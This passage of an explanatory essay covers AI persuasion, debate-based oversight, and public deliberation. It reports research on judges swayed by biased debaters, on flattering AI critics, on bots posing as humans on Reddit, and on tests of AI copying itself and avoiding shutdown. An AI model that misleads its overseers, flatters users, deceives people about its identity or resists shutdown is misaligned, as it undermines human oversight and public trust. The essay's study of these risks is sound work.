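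Letting another AI system give the verdict is riskier. After reading the same debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

### Style still matters in a debate

Judges still respond to style when they hear both sides of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate about a detective story. One model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known bias, for instance by making them longer or adding jargon. The rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

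The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary padding may have less effect. Recognising the trick may help, since the 30% of participants who could say which side had used it chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else.

People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that side spoke second. If speaking order caused this gap, the gap is the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe. But the study used only four stories and never changed the order within a story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may just have been easier.

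### Arguing against what the user believes

People can also ask a model to challenge their own view without staging a debate. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when the public still knew little about either attack. The 472 participants in one experiment and 1,042 in the other all suspected a conspiracy. Some chatted with a model that tried to change their minds, some chatted with it about an unrelated topic, and the rest read a list of the known facts.

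Arguing with the model lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the unrelated chat, and by about 6 compared with the list. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives after the assassination attempt on Trump, and the model's replies relied less on facts than they do with older conspiracy theories. They more often included open questions, calls for caution and referrals to credible sources, which is good advice even for someone whose suspicion later turns out to be right.

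The longer-term results are mixed. Two months later, people who had argued with the model about the first assassination attempt on Trump were less likely to think the truth about a second one would stay hidden. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no clear effect on beliefs about a later attack on a church, though it slightly reduced belief in conspiracies generally.

In these experiments, the researchers decided which side the model should take, but someone who asks a model to attack her own view doesn't know whether that view is wrong. In 223 of the single-adviser sessions run by Rahman and colleagues, the adviser happened to disagree with the participant's first answer. It talked 62 of the 83 people who were wrong into the right answer, but also talked 71 of the 140 who were right into the wrong one.

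The adviser was therefore about 1.5 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one (75% versus 51%), but it misled more people than it corrected, as Claude did in the quiz with money at stake. Among people with mainstream views, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 9% of sessions, compared with 23% for a single adviser.

### How critics go wrong

A critic may make the same mistakes as the writer. In a version of Irving and colleagues' image game, each debater can reveal one pixel, so a debater can expose an opponent's lie about a pixel. If it doesn't, the judge can treat the claim as true. But if both debaters are copies of one model that misremembers a study, neither will object when the other misreports it, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

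Carro and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In seven-judge panels of a single model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17% of the time and a wrong one 9% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, they gave up a right answer 11% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. So a reader who wants a second opinion should at least ask a model from another company. A person may be better still, since *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers emphasise different kinds of criticism.

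Critics can also raise objections that sound good but are false or trivial. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), experts rated a model's critiques of papers lower than its summaries, and the study calls the critiques "self-consistent but hardly insightful". Newer models probably do better, but a better critique could also make a reader less likely to look for other objections. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that a detailed AI critique can influence which issues human reviewers attend to, so a reader should write down her own objections before she asks for the critic's.

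Flattery is another risk, because training on people's ratings teaches models to agree with their users. Suppose a neutral critic reports a serious flaw in 80% of bad essays and 20% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the user first says that she disagrees with the essay, a flattering critic might report a serious flaw in 98% of bad essays and 90% of good ones. The ratio is then about 1.1, so she learns almost nothing from a reported flaw about whether the essay is good. She can reduce this risk by asking for criticism of essays on both sides, in separate conversations, without saying which side she is on.

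The two sides may also be unequal. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best, but all four worked less well as the gap between the systems grew. A lobby group could pay for the best model and give it the records of every district, while a reader asks a free chatbot to criticise the result. Even a clever critic can't mention fifteen bad districts if it has no way to find them.

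If both models are much more capable than the judge, she may not be able to tell a sophisticated lie from the truth. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models should cooperate to resolve their disagreement, as people do with a mediator, instead of trying to beat each other. That would remove the reward for misleading the judge, but if the models agreed on something false, no opponent would point out the error to her.

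### Who checks the critic?

A board that doubts an essay and turns to a critic must then decide whether to trust the critic. It could ask another model to criticise the criticism, but then it would have to decide whether to trust that model, and so on without end. Irving and colleagues noted this problem in 2018, writing that flaws can have flaws of their own. Kovařík and Carey add that a second debate about whether the first was fair might be harder to judge than the original question.

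*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used one AI system to review submitted papers and a second to look for problems in the reviews. The organisers then read every flagged review themselves. But the second system never saw the papers, so it could notice that a review was rude or vague but not that a confident criticism was wrong about the paper.

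The board doesn't have to trust a critic if the criticism points to something the board can check. "The essay leaves out fifteen districts, and the state lists their results on this page" is useful even if it comes from a model that flatters, makes mistakes or is used by the other side, because the board can open the page. A critic that says only "the methodology is weak" gives the board nothing to check. The quotes in the experiment by Khan and colleagues helped in the same way, since the judges could rely on them without trusting either debater.

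The detective stories offer some support for this approach. Of the people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. The first group may just have been better at solving the stories, so telling everyone to look for physical evidence might not help as much.

A reader can make it a rule to ignore any objection that the critic can't tie to a source, a calculation or a missing fact. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate to train models on mathematics, similarly instructs its judge to ignore persuasive language and to reject any solution that relies on an advanced result without proving it, because the model may have made the result up. Like ignoring essays without links, the reader's rule would also exclude the teacher who has no data.

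Suppose a critic makes ten specific objections to an essay, only three of them are true, and each takes five minutes to check. A reader who checks all ten spends 50 minutes and finds three real flaws. The seven false objections waste 35 minutes but don't mislead her.

The listener still has to decide how much the flaws found by an AI critic matter. A hostile critic could find ten real but trivial mistakes in an excellent essay, and a listener who judged by the count would reject it. Having the critic review the rival essay too helps, because the listener can then see whether it has just as many mistakes.

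Some disputes never narrow to a fact that the listener can check. Two models might agree on every district's results and disagree only about how to adjust them for family income, which nobody on the board knows how to do. The board then needs a statistician it has reason to trust, but it at least knows from the debate what to ask her.

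## Does public deliberation still favour the better argument?

When a school board votes on a four-day week, the parents on the losing side have to live with the result, so they need a reason to accept it even if they think it is wrong. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought fair public argument could give them one. In such a discussion, people yield only to what he called the "unforced force of the better argument", not to money, threats or rank.

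### What people assume when they argue

Habermas distinguishes strategic from communicative ways of getting people to cooperate. A timetable company acts strategically if it offers the board a discount, because the offer appeals to what the board wants and not to whether the short week is a good idea. Parents act communicatively when they try to agree on what is reasonable and will give reasons if asked.

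According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that people who argue seriously have to assume four things:

- the discussion leaves out nobody who could make a relevant contribution
- everyone has an equal voice
- people say what they honestly think, without deceiving others or themselves
- nothing in the procedure coerces anyone.

Real meetings rarely satisfy all these conditions, and nobody can prove that one has. But people can use the conditions to judge which complaints justify rejecting an outcome. Parents have good reason to reject it, for example, if they discover that the chair let only supporters speak. If they look for such faults and find none, they can treat the outcome as reasonable even if they disagree with it.

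Habermas applied the same idea to the law, arguing that a law is legitimate only if all citizens could agree to it in a properly organised process of discussion. Elsewhere he asks only for a process inclusive enough for citizens to presume that its results are reasonable. Critics have long complained that his theory ignores imbalances of power, according to NPR's *Acclaimed 20th century philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96* (2026).

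Language models make the assumption of honesty the hardest to rely on. Habermas thought people test sincerity by comparing what someone says with what they do. A father who claims to worry about teachers' workload but has opposed every plan to hire more of them gives other parents a reason to doubt him. An automated account with a made-up name has no record for them to check. McKenna similarly argues that human persuaders have "skin in the game" because they must at least appear to believe what they say, while a model has nothing at stake. He adds that this isn't always a disadvantage, since people with something at stake often lie.

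### Legitimacy and truth

Some philosophers defend democracy as a good way of finding the truth about justice or the common good. Trejo-Mathys, in *Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Authority and Legitimacy*, points out that this defence raises the question of whether another system would find the truth more reliably. If a panel of experts were right more often than voters, that would be a reason to let the panel rule, though someone who values democracy because everyone takes part could still prefer the vote. Habermas combines both reasons for valuing democracy, since he thinks fair procedures matter partly because people learn from them.

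The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, is the best-known mathematical argument that voters find the truth. If 101 voters judge a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right. In the invented example of the reader and her essays, language models cut her accuracy from 70% to 54%. A majority of 101 independent voters like her would still be right about 79% of the time. But if they all read the same essay and react the same way, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is no more accurate than one voter.

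Easy persuasion can therefore make deliberation worse at finding the truth while leaving the procedure fair. Suppose every parent has the same model, the same time to speak and an honest opinion, but the essays have convinced them of false claims as often as true ones. The meeting could come close to Habermas's conditions and still lead to a bad decision. An unfair procedure can also make a good decision more likely. If a software company secretly runs 500 accounts that pose as parents and argue for the better policy, the board is more likely to choose it. But the parents who lose have a justified complaint, because the company deceived them and drowned them out.

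### The marketplace of arguments

McKenna thinks the main political danger of persuasive AI is that a few powerful actors could dominate public argument. This could happen even if models aren't unusually persuasive. Nobody can think of every relevant argument alone, so people depend on newspapers, universities, think tanks and one another to supply them. He calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". Ideally it gives people a representative sample, with the central arguments for every position and a proportionate number of weaker ones.

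He argues that models remove most of the time and labour that limited how many arguments anyone could produce, so whoever runs them can flood public debate with arguments. He adds that only a handful of companies have the money and skill to build a leading model. Those companies could therefore determine which arguments people hear, and even well-meaning ones might be wrong about which conclusions are true.

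The second step is weaker than the first. Leading models are hard to build, but almost anyone can use one, and some capable models are free to download and run without the developer's permission. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed that even a small model can become nearly as persuasive as a much larger one. A lobby group and its opponents can therefore both use persuasive AI without owning an AI company.

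AI companies still influence what their models will argue for. Few people would object to GPT-5.2 usually refusing to promote conspiracy theories. But a popular model that argued slightly better for low taxes than for high ones could bias thousands of essays without anybody organising a campaign.

### If every side has the same tools

If each side of every dispute had an equally good model, no side could win just because it had the better writer. But the marketplace of ideas would still not be representative in McKenna's sense, because every side could produce as many arguments as it liked, however weak its evidence. With such models, smokers in the 1960s would have seen as many excellent essays denying that smoking causes cancer as essays showing that it does, and the evidence would have seemed evenly balanced, as the tobacco companies wanted.

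Money would also still matter, since somebody has to pay to reach readers. Suppose an essay costs £500 to write and 50p to deliver to each home. A company with £10,500 can reach 20,000 homes, while a parents' group with £1,000 can reach 1,000. If a model writes the essays for free, the company can reach 21,000 homes and the parents 2,000. The parents have doubled their audience, but the company's is still more than ten times as large.

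Rivals who use the same few models may also overlook the same arguments. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns that feedback between people and AI systems is already making ideas more alike. If the models' answers all omit the short week's effect on bus drivers' wages, the issue may never come up unless a driver attends the meeting.

McKenna considers a longer-term worry based on John Stuart Mill, who held that someone who knows only her own side of a case knows little even of that. If people leave arguing to machines, eventually nobody might understand the reasons behind important beliefs. McKenna is unsure this would happen, because nobody has explained step by step why having such tools would make people stop thinking for themselves.

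### Automated comments and undercover bots

Campaigns could fake public opinion before they had language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on repealing net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all websites equally. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, and a 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

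Investigators can spot fake comment campaigns partly because the comments repeat the same phrases. Language models remove that clue. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, a very early model, to write 1,001 different comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the 1,810 comments the government received. People he surveyed did no better than chance at telling them from human comments. He then told the officials what he had done.

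In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators. GPT-3 wrote some of the emails and students wrote the rest. Legislators' response rates to the two kinds differed by less than two percentage points.

In 2025 the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles received more than 20,000 comments opposing new rules on gas heaters. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that they came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. Agency staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five. Nobody can show that the comments decided the vote, since the rules also had many real opponents.

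Over four months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. The forum bans undisclosed AI. Some accounts claimed false identities, including those of a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. The researchers reported in a draft paper that the bots changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters did, but they dropped plans to publish after users protested. The size of the difference is uncertain because they had not randomly assigned posts to humans and bots.

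In these cases the deception is a problem even if every argument is good. An official who reads 1,000 comments about Medicaid wants to know what reasons people have and how many people hold them. Comments written by a model can give good reasons and still mislead the official about the number of supporters.

### An AI mediator

The most hopeful evidence comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants, usually in groups of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

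1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. Participants ranked the leading drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system revised the statement in light of the criticisms, and participants ranked the new versions.

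To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine wrote longer statements, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

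The machine's lead over the human mediators was modest, and those mediators were amateurs who couldn't revise their statements in response to criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but they found no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

Mediation also brought groups closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of people on one side from the share on the other, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but did not change in groups that only read one another's opinions. People also seemed to move closer in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation itself may matter more than who does it.

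Minorities made up 29% of participants on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in the revised ones, so the statements did not simply reflect the majority view. Even so, people moved towards the majority's position more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers then repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

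But agreement is not evidence that the better argument won. The machine is designed to find statements people will endorse, and it can't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that results rose in every district with a four-day week, their favourite statement may well repeat the mistake. Tessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process. The 200-person assembly also heard no experts.

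Even an agreement on values can be shallow. The statement "The district should put its pupils first" might please everyone because it avoids the question. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not want discussions designed to produce consensus. It also cites Palomo Hernández's argument that choosing what the system maximises and how it combines opinions means choosing what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair record of where they still disagree.

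*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up to the study, says that people can't easily see how the models turned their opinions into a statement, which could undermine the statement's legitimacy. The model that predicts preferences may also misread people who write in non-standard English. A parent can check whether her objection appears in the revised text, but she can't tell whether a statement she would have preferred lost the simulated election.

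The system saves the mediator more time than it saves the participants, who must still read and write. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more people to take part, but someone whose representative accepts a compromise may never hear the argument for it.

### What institutions could do

| Response | Main benefit | Main cost |
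|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | Members have time to hear all sides and question experts | It is expensive, and few people can take part |
| Limits on automated participation | One person can't pose as thousands | They can exclude people who need anonymity or help with writing |
| Disclosure | Listeners learn who is behind an argument | Dishonest campaigns may ignore the rule |
| Equal access to AI tools | Poorer groups can answer richer ones | Everyone has more to read |

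In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose ordinary people at random, give them expert evidence and ask for recommendations. Campaigners can still use AI to prepare their evidence, but submitting more essays doesn't gain them more seats. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban a year later. Voters don't always agree with an assembly. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments that had grown out of another assembly, though the government had changed the wording.

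Assemblies are also slow and costly. France spent more than €5 million on a climate assembly of 150 people. The organisers have a good deal of power because they choose the experts. The rest of the public has to trust members who heard arguments that the public did not.

Limits on automated participation could rely on the personhood credentials described earlier. A ban on AI-written text would be cruder and would shut out an immigrant parent who asks a model to turn her notes into good English. Officials could instead count each argument once, however many letters repeat it. American agencies already have to answer significant points in public comments and don't have to treat comments as votes. But somebody would still have to find the one new point among 20,000 letters, and officials would learn less about how many people care.

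Disclosure seems to work better when it reveals a campaign's aim and not just its use of AI, as in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. A rule could require campaigns to name their sponsors and publish their bots' instructions, but without audits it would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage. The rule should probably exempt people who use AI only to improve their own writing, or readers may treat them like lobbyists.

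Equal access could mean that a city pays for parents' and tenants' groups to use a good model and the same data as the companies they oppose. This would help a group that has a strong case but nobody to write it up. It would also help groups with weak cases, and the city would have to choose a supplier, whose model might favour one side.

McKenna doubts that rules can keep persuasive AI out of political conflict. Suppose a government lets health officials use persuasive chatbots as long as the chatbots argue for what is true. People who distrust a new vaccine will deny that they do, and the rule will become another thing to fight about. Rules about who is speaking and who paid are easier to apply to both sides, because officials can enforce them without first deciding who is right.

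### Communities that shut out argument

People can also use AI to defend themselves against persuasion. A church, a political party or an online group could give its members an assistant that screens their messages and attaches a rebuttal to every outside argument. This could protect them from fraud and secret campaigns, but it could also make them almost impossible to persuade.

Suppose the assistant blocks 99% of bad outside arguments and 90% of good ones. If good and bad arguments are equally common, one that gets through is ten times as likely to be good as bad. But nine out of ten good arguments never reach the members, who may feel well informed because they have seen a convincing answer to everything else. Two rival communities could have equally good tools and freedom of speech and still learn little from each other.

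A government could ban such filters, but it would then be deciding which arguments people have to hear. That would also be coercion, and few people would want their political opponents to have that power. A community could instead choose an assistant that checks sources and calculations without looking at the conclusion, and have it show members the best opposing argument each month. Members who don't want their beliefs challenged have little reason to ask for this, and leaders whose position depends on those beliefs have a reason to prevent it.

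## What does cheap persuasion do to the public argument about AI?

When a school board asks a language model about the four-day week, the company that built the model has no financial stake in the answer. But if the board asks whether schools should restrict chatbots, the company could gain or lose customers depending on the answer. The same conflict of interest arises when a voter asks a chatbot whether governments should regulate AI more strictly, or whether AI could escape human control. Much of the argument she gets will also be about things that haven't happened yet, so she can't check it against the outcome.

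### Asking an AI about AI

Developers train models to talk about themselves in particular ways. If a company trains its chatbot to call itself harmless whether or not that is true, the chatbot's assurance has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence either way. A chatbot that tells a frightened user that AI will destroy humanity gives her no better evidence, since it would argue the opposite if she asked.

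People on both sides of the debate also have interests. AI companies benefit from reassurance if it keeps regulation light. They can also benefit from alarm, because a technology powerful enough to be dangerous sounds valuable to investors, and strict rules may be harder on smaller rivals. Charities that warn about AI depend on donors who think the danger is serious. Ben Horowitz, whose firm invests in AI companies, says four conditions for models to build better successors remain unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026). He may be right, but his claim needs as much checking as a charity's warning.

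Very few experiments seem to have tested whether chatbots change people's views about AI risk or regulation, and few seem to have tested whether models favour their developers' interests. In one worrying incident in July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's posts before answering some political questions. Musk controlled Grok's developer, xAI, which then changed the model's instructions. But this is one case of a model following its owner's opinions, and it doesn't show that the model generally argues for whatever makes its developer money.

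A proper test of whether models favour the companies that made them would need models from at least two companies. Suppose models from companies A and B each write an essay supporting a rule that would hurt A and another supporting a rule that would hurt B, and readers rate the essays without knowing who wrote them. If A's model scores 60 on the rule that hurts A and 70 on the other, the first rule may just be harder to defend. But if B's model scores higher on the rule that hurts A, favouritism is a more likely explanation.

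### Eight weeks of argument

People who disagree about AI risk have already tried arguing at length. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2023. It brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, paid for the project and helped find the worried participants.

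Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Not all of this small change came from arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

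The worried group's final median corresponds to odds of about 1 to 4, and the sceptics' to about 1 to 830. A sceptic would therefore need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 200 to reach the worried group's estimate. An essay with a ratio of 1.09, like the convincing AI-written essays in the earlier invented example, would raise her estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Many participants had probably heard the main arguments before, in which case hearing them again should not have moved them much. But 20% and 0.12% don't both seem like reasonable responses to the same evidence, so at least one group had probably misjudged it badly.

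The disagreement was partly about what kind of argument to trust. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, much as Scott Alexander refuses to be argued into strange beliefs. They had a point, because if an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely to hold given the ones before it, the whole argument is only about 33% likely to hold. But reassuring arguments can have many steps too. One such argument is that developers will notice a danger, agree that it is serious, find a solution and apply it before a rival releases a similar model.

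Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it did, and the worried participants would worry less if it didn't. But on average, learning the answer would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried participant.

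The groups mostly wanted different evidence. The worried participants cared most about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the first group without changing the second group's views. Members of both groups also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds, which is reasonable if those peers have examined new evidence.

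The sceptics and the worried group agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics' median probability that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years was 30%, compared with 40% for the worried group. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

Eighty hours of discussion barely moved informed sceptics, so an unlimited supply of essays probably won't settle the question for them either. However, these people argued with one another before models could argue as well as they do now. People with weaker opinions are easier to persuade, and models have shifted views on other political issues by about ten points in a single conversation. A campaign could therefore make the public more alarmed or more reassured about AI without changing specialists' views.

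### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Some claims in this debate are about the present, and people can offer better evidence for them. One is that AI is speeding up AI research, which worries people who fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can make it safe. People mean different things by this claim. In a research note, METR (2026) explains that some writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any case in which better AI helps produce better AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to keep accelerating progress, or for AI that does the research without people. A company could truthfully make the weakest version of the claim and leave readers worried about the strongest.

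The argument for the strong version dates to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, which would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), nine economists and AI researchers answer that an explosion may not follow, because new ideas may become harder to find and research may run short of chips or data. A model could write a good essay for either view whether or not AI was helping researchers at all, so finding out whether it is helping them requires measurement.

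The published measurements vary widely.

| Measure | Who supplied the figures | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Technical workers' estimates of their own productivity, early 2026 | Workers, in a METR survey | 1.4–2 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates, using Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | About 4 times |
| Anthropic staff's estimates, using its best internal model, October 2026 | Staff, in polls and interviews | About 12 times |
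| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic | About 8 times |
| Rate at which Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks, after October 2025 compared with before | METR, using Anthropic's data | 1.9 times |

The staff estimates are the weakest evidence here. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then and may well save time now, but the experiment shows that people can misjudge their effect. Counting code avoids that problem, but eight times as much code isn't necessarily eight times as much progress.

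In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

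Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and had its own models rate them. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). The rise since February may be more informative than the 26%, because a rater that similarly overstated Claude's role in both months would inflate both figures. But for that comparison to work, Anthropic would have to use the same rater and similar records each time.

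Readers also can't tell from the 26% how much faster the research goes. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 divided by 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people have to check what it produces. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

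### Could the speed-up sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep getting faster even if nobody added more researchers or chips. In the simplest version of their calculation, this happens if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to train an equally capable model. The economists put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, and put the last term at about 6.5. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

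Nobody has measured that directly. As a rough substitute, the economists took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and spread it over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. This gives a gain of about 9% per point (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09), which is below the threshold.

That result is reassuring, but it deserves as much scrutiny as an alarming one. The reasoning comes from outside Anthropic, but the fourfold gain comes from its staff. If they had only doubled their productivity, the figure would be about 4% a point and the result even more reassuring. However, the paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, not threefold. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% exceeds it. Two of the economists describe the calculation in METR's note as very loose and say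 they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The newer staff estimate of 12 times doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the staff were using a newer model. Gains of 15% a point over 16 points would compound to a little more than nine times, which is below 12. But if the newer model scores six points higher than Opus 4.8, the staff would have to be about 22 times as productive as before to cross the threshold.

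### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR's November 2026 report, written after 11 weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026). On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

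Staff could easily report a twelvefold gain even if AI had done little to speed up the company's research as a whole. A near-doubling in the rate of improvement would be harder to explain in that case, so it is stronger evidence, even though the number is much smaller. But the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate how much the models have improved, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

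Readers can't check the analysis, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said publishing the details would help competitors and show others how to go faster. That may be true, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like to hear that its research had doubled in speed.

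So readers have to rely on METR's reputation. One reason to trust METR is that it has publicly disputed a reassuring claim by Anthropic before. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic published an argument about the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that staff surveys of the kind Anthropic used are hard to calibrate, and that research could accelerate a great deal before AI fully automates it. But METR's report and the economists' paper are not independent, because the paper's lead author works at METR and METR helped fund the paper.

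### Forecasts that have come due

Unlike the evidence above, forecasts commit people to an answer before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May that asked about METR's time horizon, which measures how long a human expert needs for the software tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the best model's time horizon was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

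On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The public's forecast was already too low, and the experts' looked likely to be. This suggests people were underestimating how fast AI was improving, but the forecasts covered only one question about one benchmark. The result also doesn't show why AI was improving, so it is only indirect evidence that AI was speeding up the research.

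The same survey included a question about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median forecast was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Those forecasts may be wrong by decades in either direction, and the error on the time horizon is only a weak reason to move them earlier.

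*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is more specific and more alarming. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and one of the two endings is human extinction. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace they predicted, while most of their other predictions were on track. At that pace, an event the scenario put two years after publication would take about three years.

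The scenario also had AI speeding up algorithmic progress by 50% by early 2026. METR's figure of 1.9 for October is broadly consistent with that, but it is for a later date and measures something different. Anyone who predicted in April 2025 that progress would stall should be graded on the same measures, and would probably do worse.

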